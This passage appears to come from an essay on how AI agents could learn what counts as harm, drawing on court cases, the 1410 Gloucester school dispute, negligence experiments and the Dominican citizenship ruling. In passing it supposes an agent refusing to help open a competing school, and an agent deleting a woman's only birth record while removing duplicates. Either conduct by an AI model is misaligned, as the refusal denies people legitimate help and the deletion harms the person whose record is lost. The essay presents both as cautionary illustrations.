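What counts as harm depends largely on causes, so people can often check a model's answer about it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a judge in Washington, DC, who asked a model whether leaving a dog in a car for more than an hour at 98 degrees Fahrenheit would harm the dog. The paper objects that in legal interpretation a model can present one evaluative reading of a word as if it were an empirical fact. This seems less worrying for the dog, where a vet with a thermometer could settle most of the question,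 than for "landscaping", a word another judge asked ChatGPT about. The meaning of "landscaping" depends only on how people use it, and *Prompting from the bench* (2025) argues that training on huge amounts of text does not by itself prepare models to find ordinary meaning.

Rules matter more when an agent must decide which losses to avoid causing. In 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester complained to an English court that a rival's new school had forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The court gave them no remedy, though they had lost money. If the rival had instead stolen 28 pence per pupil each quarter, they would have lost the same amount, but through theft. An agent that learned *harm* from falls in people's incomes would treat the two cases alike, and might refuse to help anyone open a competing school.

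Custom affects when people blame someone for a harm. Arbel also repeated an experiment by Christopher Jaeger about people who cause accidents after failing to take a precaution. On a 21-point scale, participants judged them about 5 points more negligent when 90 per cent of others took the precaution than when 10 per cent did. Whether the precaution was cheap made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could be chance. The models' answers shifted by 9.7 and 4.4 points, so this time they exaggerated the human differences. A learner could observe how common a precaution is, but that might differ from town to town.

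Some harms exist only through institutions. In September 2013 the Constitutional Court of the Dominican Republic ruled that people born there to foreign parents without legal residence had not become citizens at birth, and it applied this to births as far back as 1929. Juliana Deguis Pierre, who was born in the country, brought the case after officials refused her an identity card. The ruling had no physical or financial effect that day on the many others it covered. Its practical effects came later, one person at a time, when officials asked for papers and turned people away. A learner could identify the loss of citizenship immediately from the text of the judgment, but not how many officials would act on it. If it only observed events, it could detect the refusals but might not connect them. Neither source would show how much a person minded no longer being Dominican, which is also part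 of the harm.

The legislature restored citizenship to some of these people in 2014, whereas a law cannot cure an infection. But an agent can cause the same kind of harm without any change in the law. If someone asks it to remove duplicates from a civil register and it deletes the only record of a woman's birth, she is still a citizen but may be unable to prove it. Nobody will be physically hurt or complain at the time, and she may not find out until she applies for a passport.
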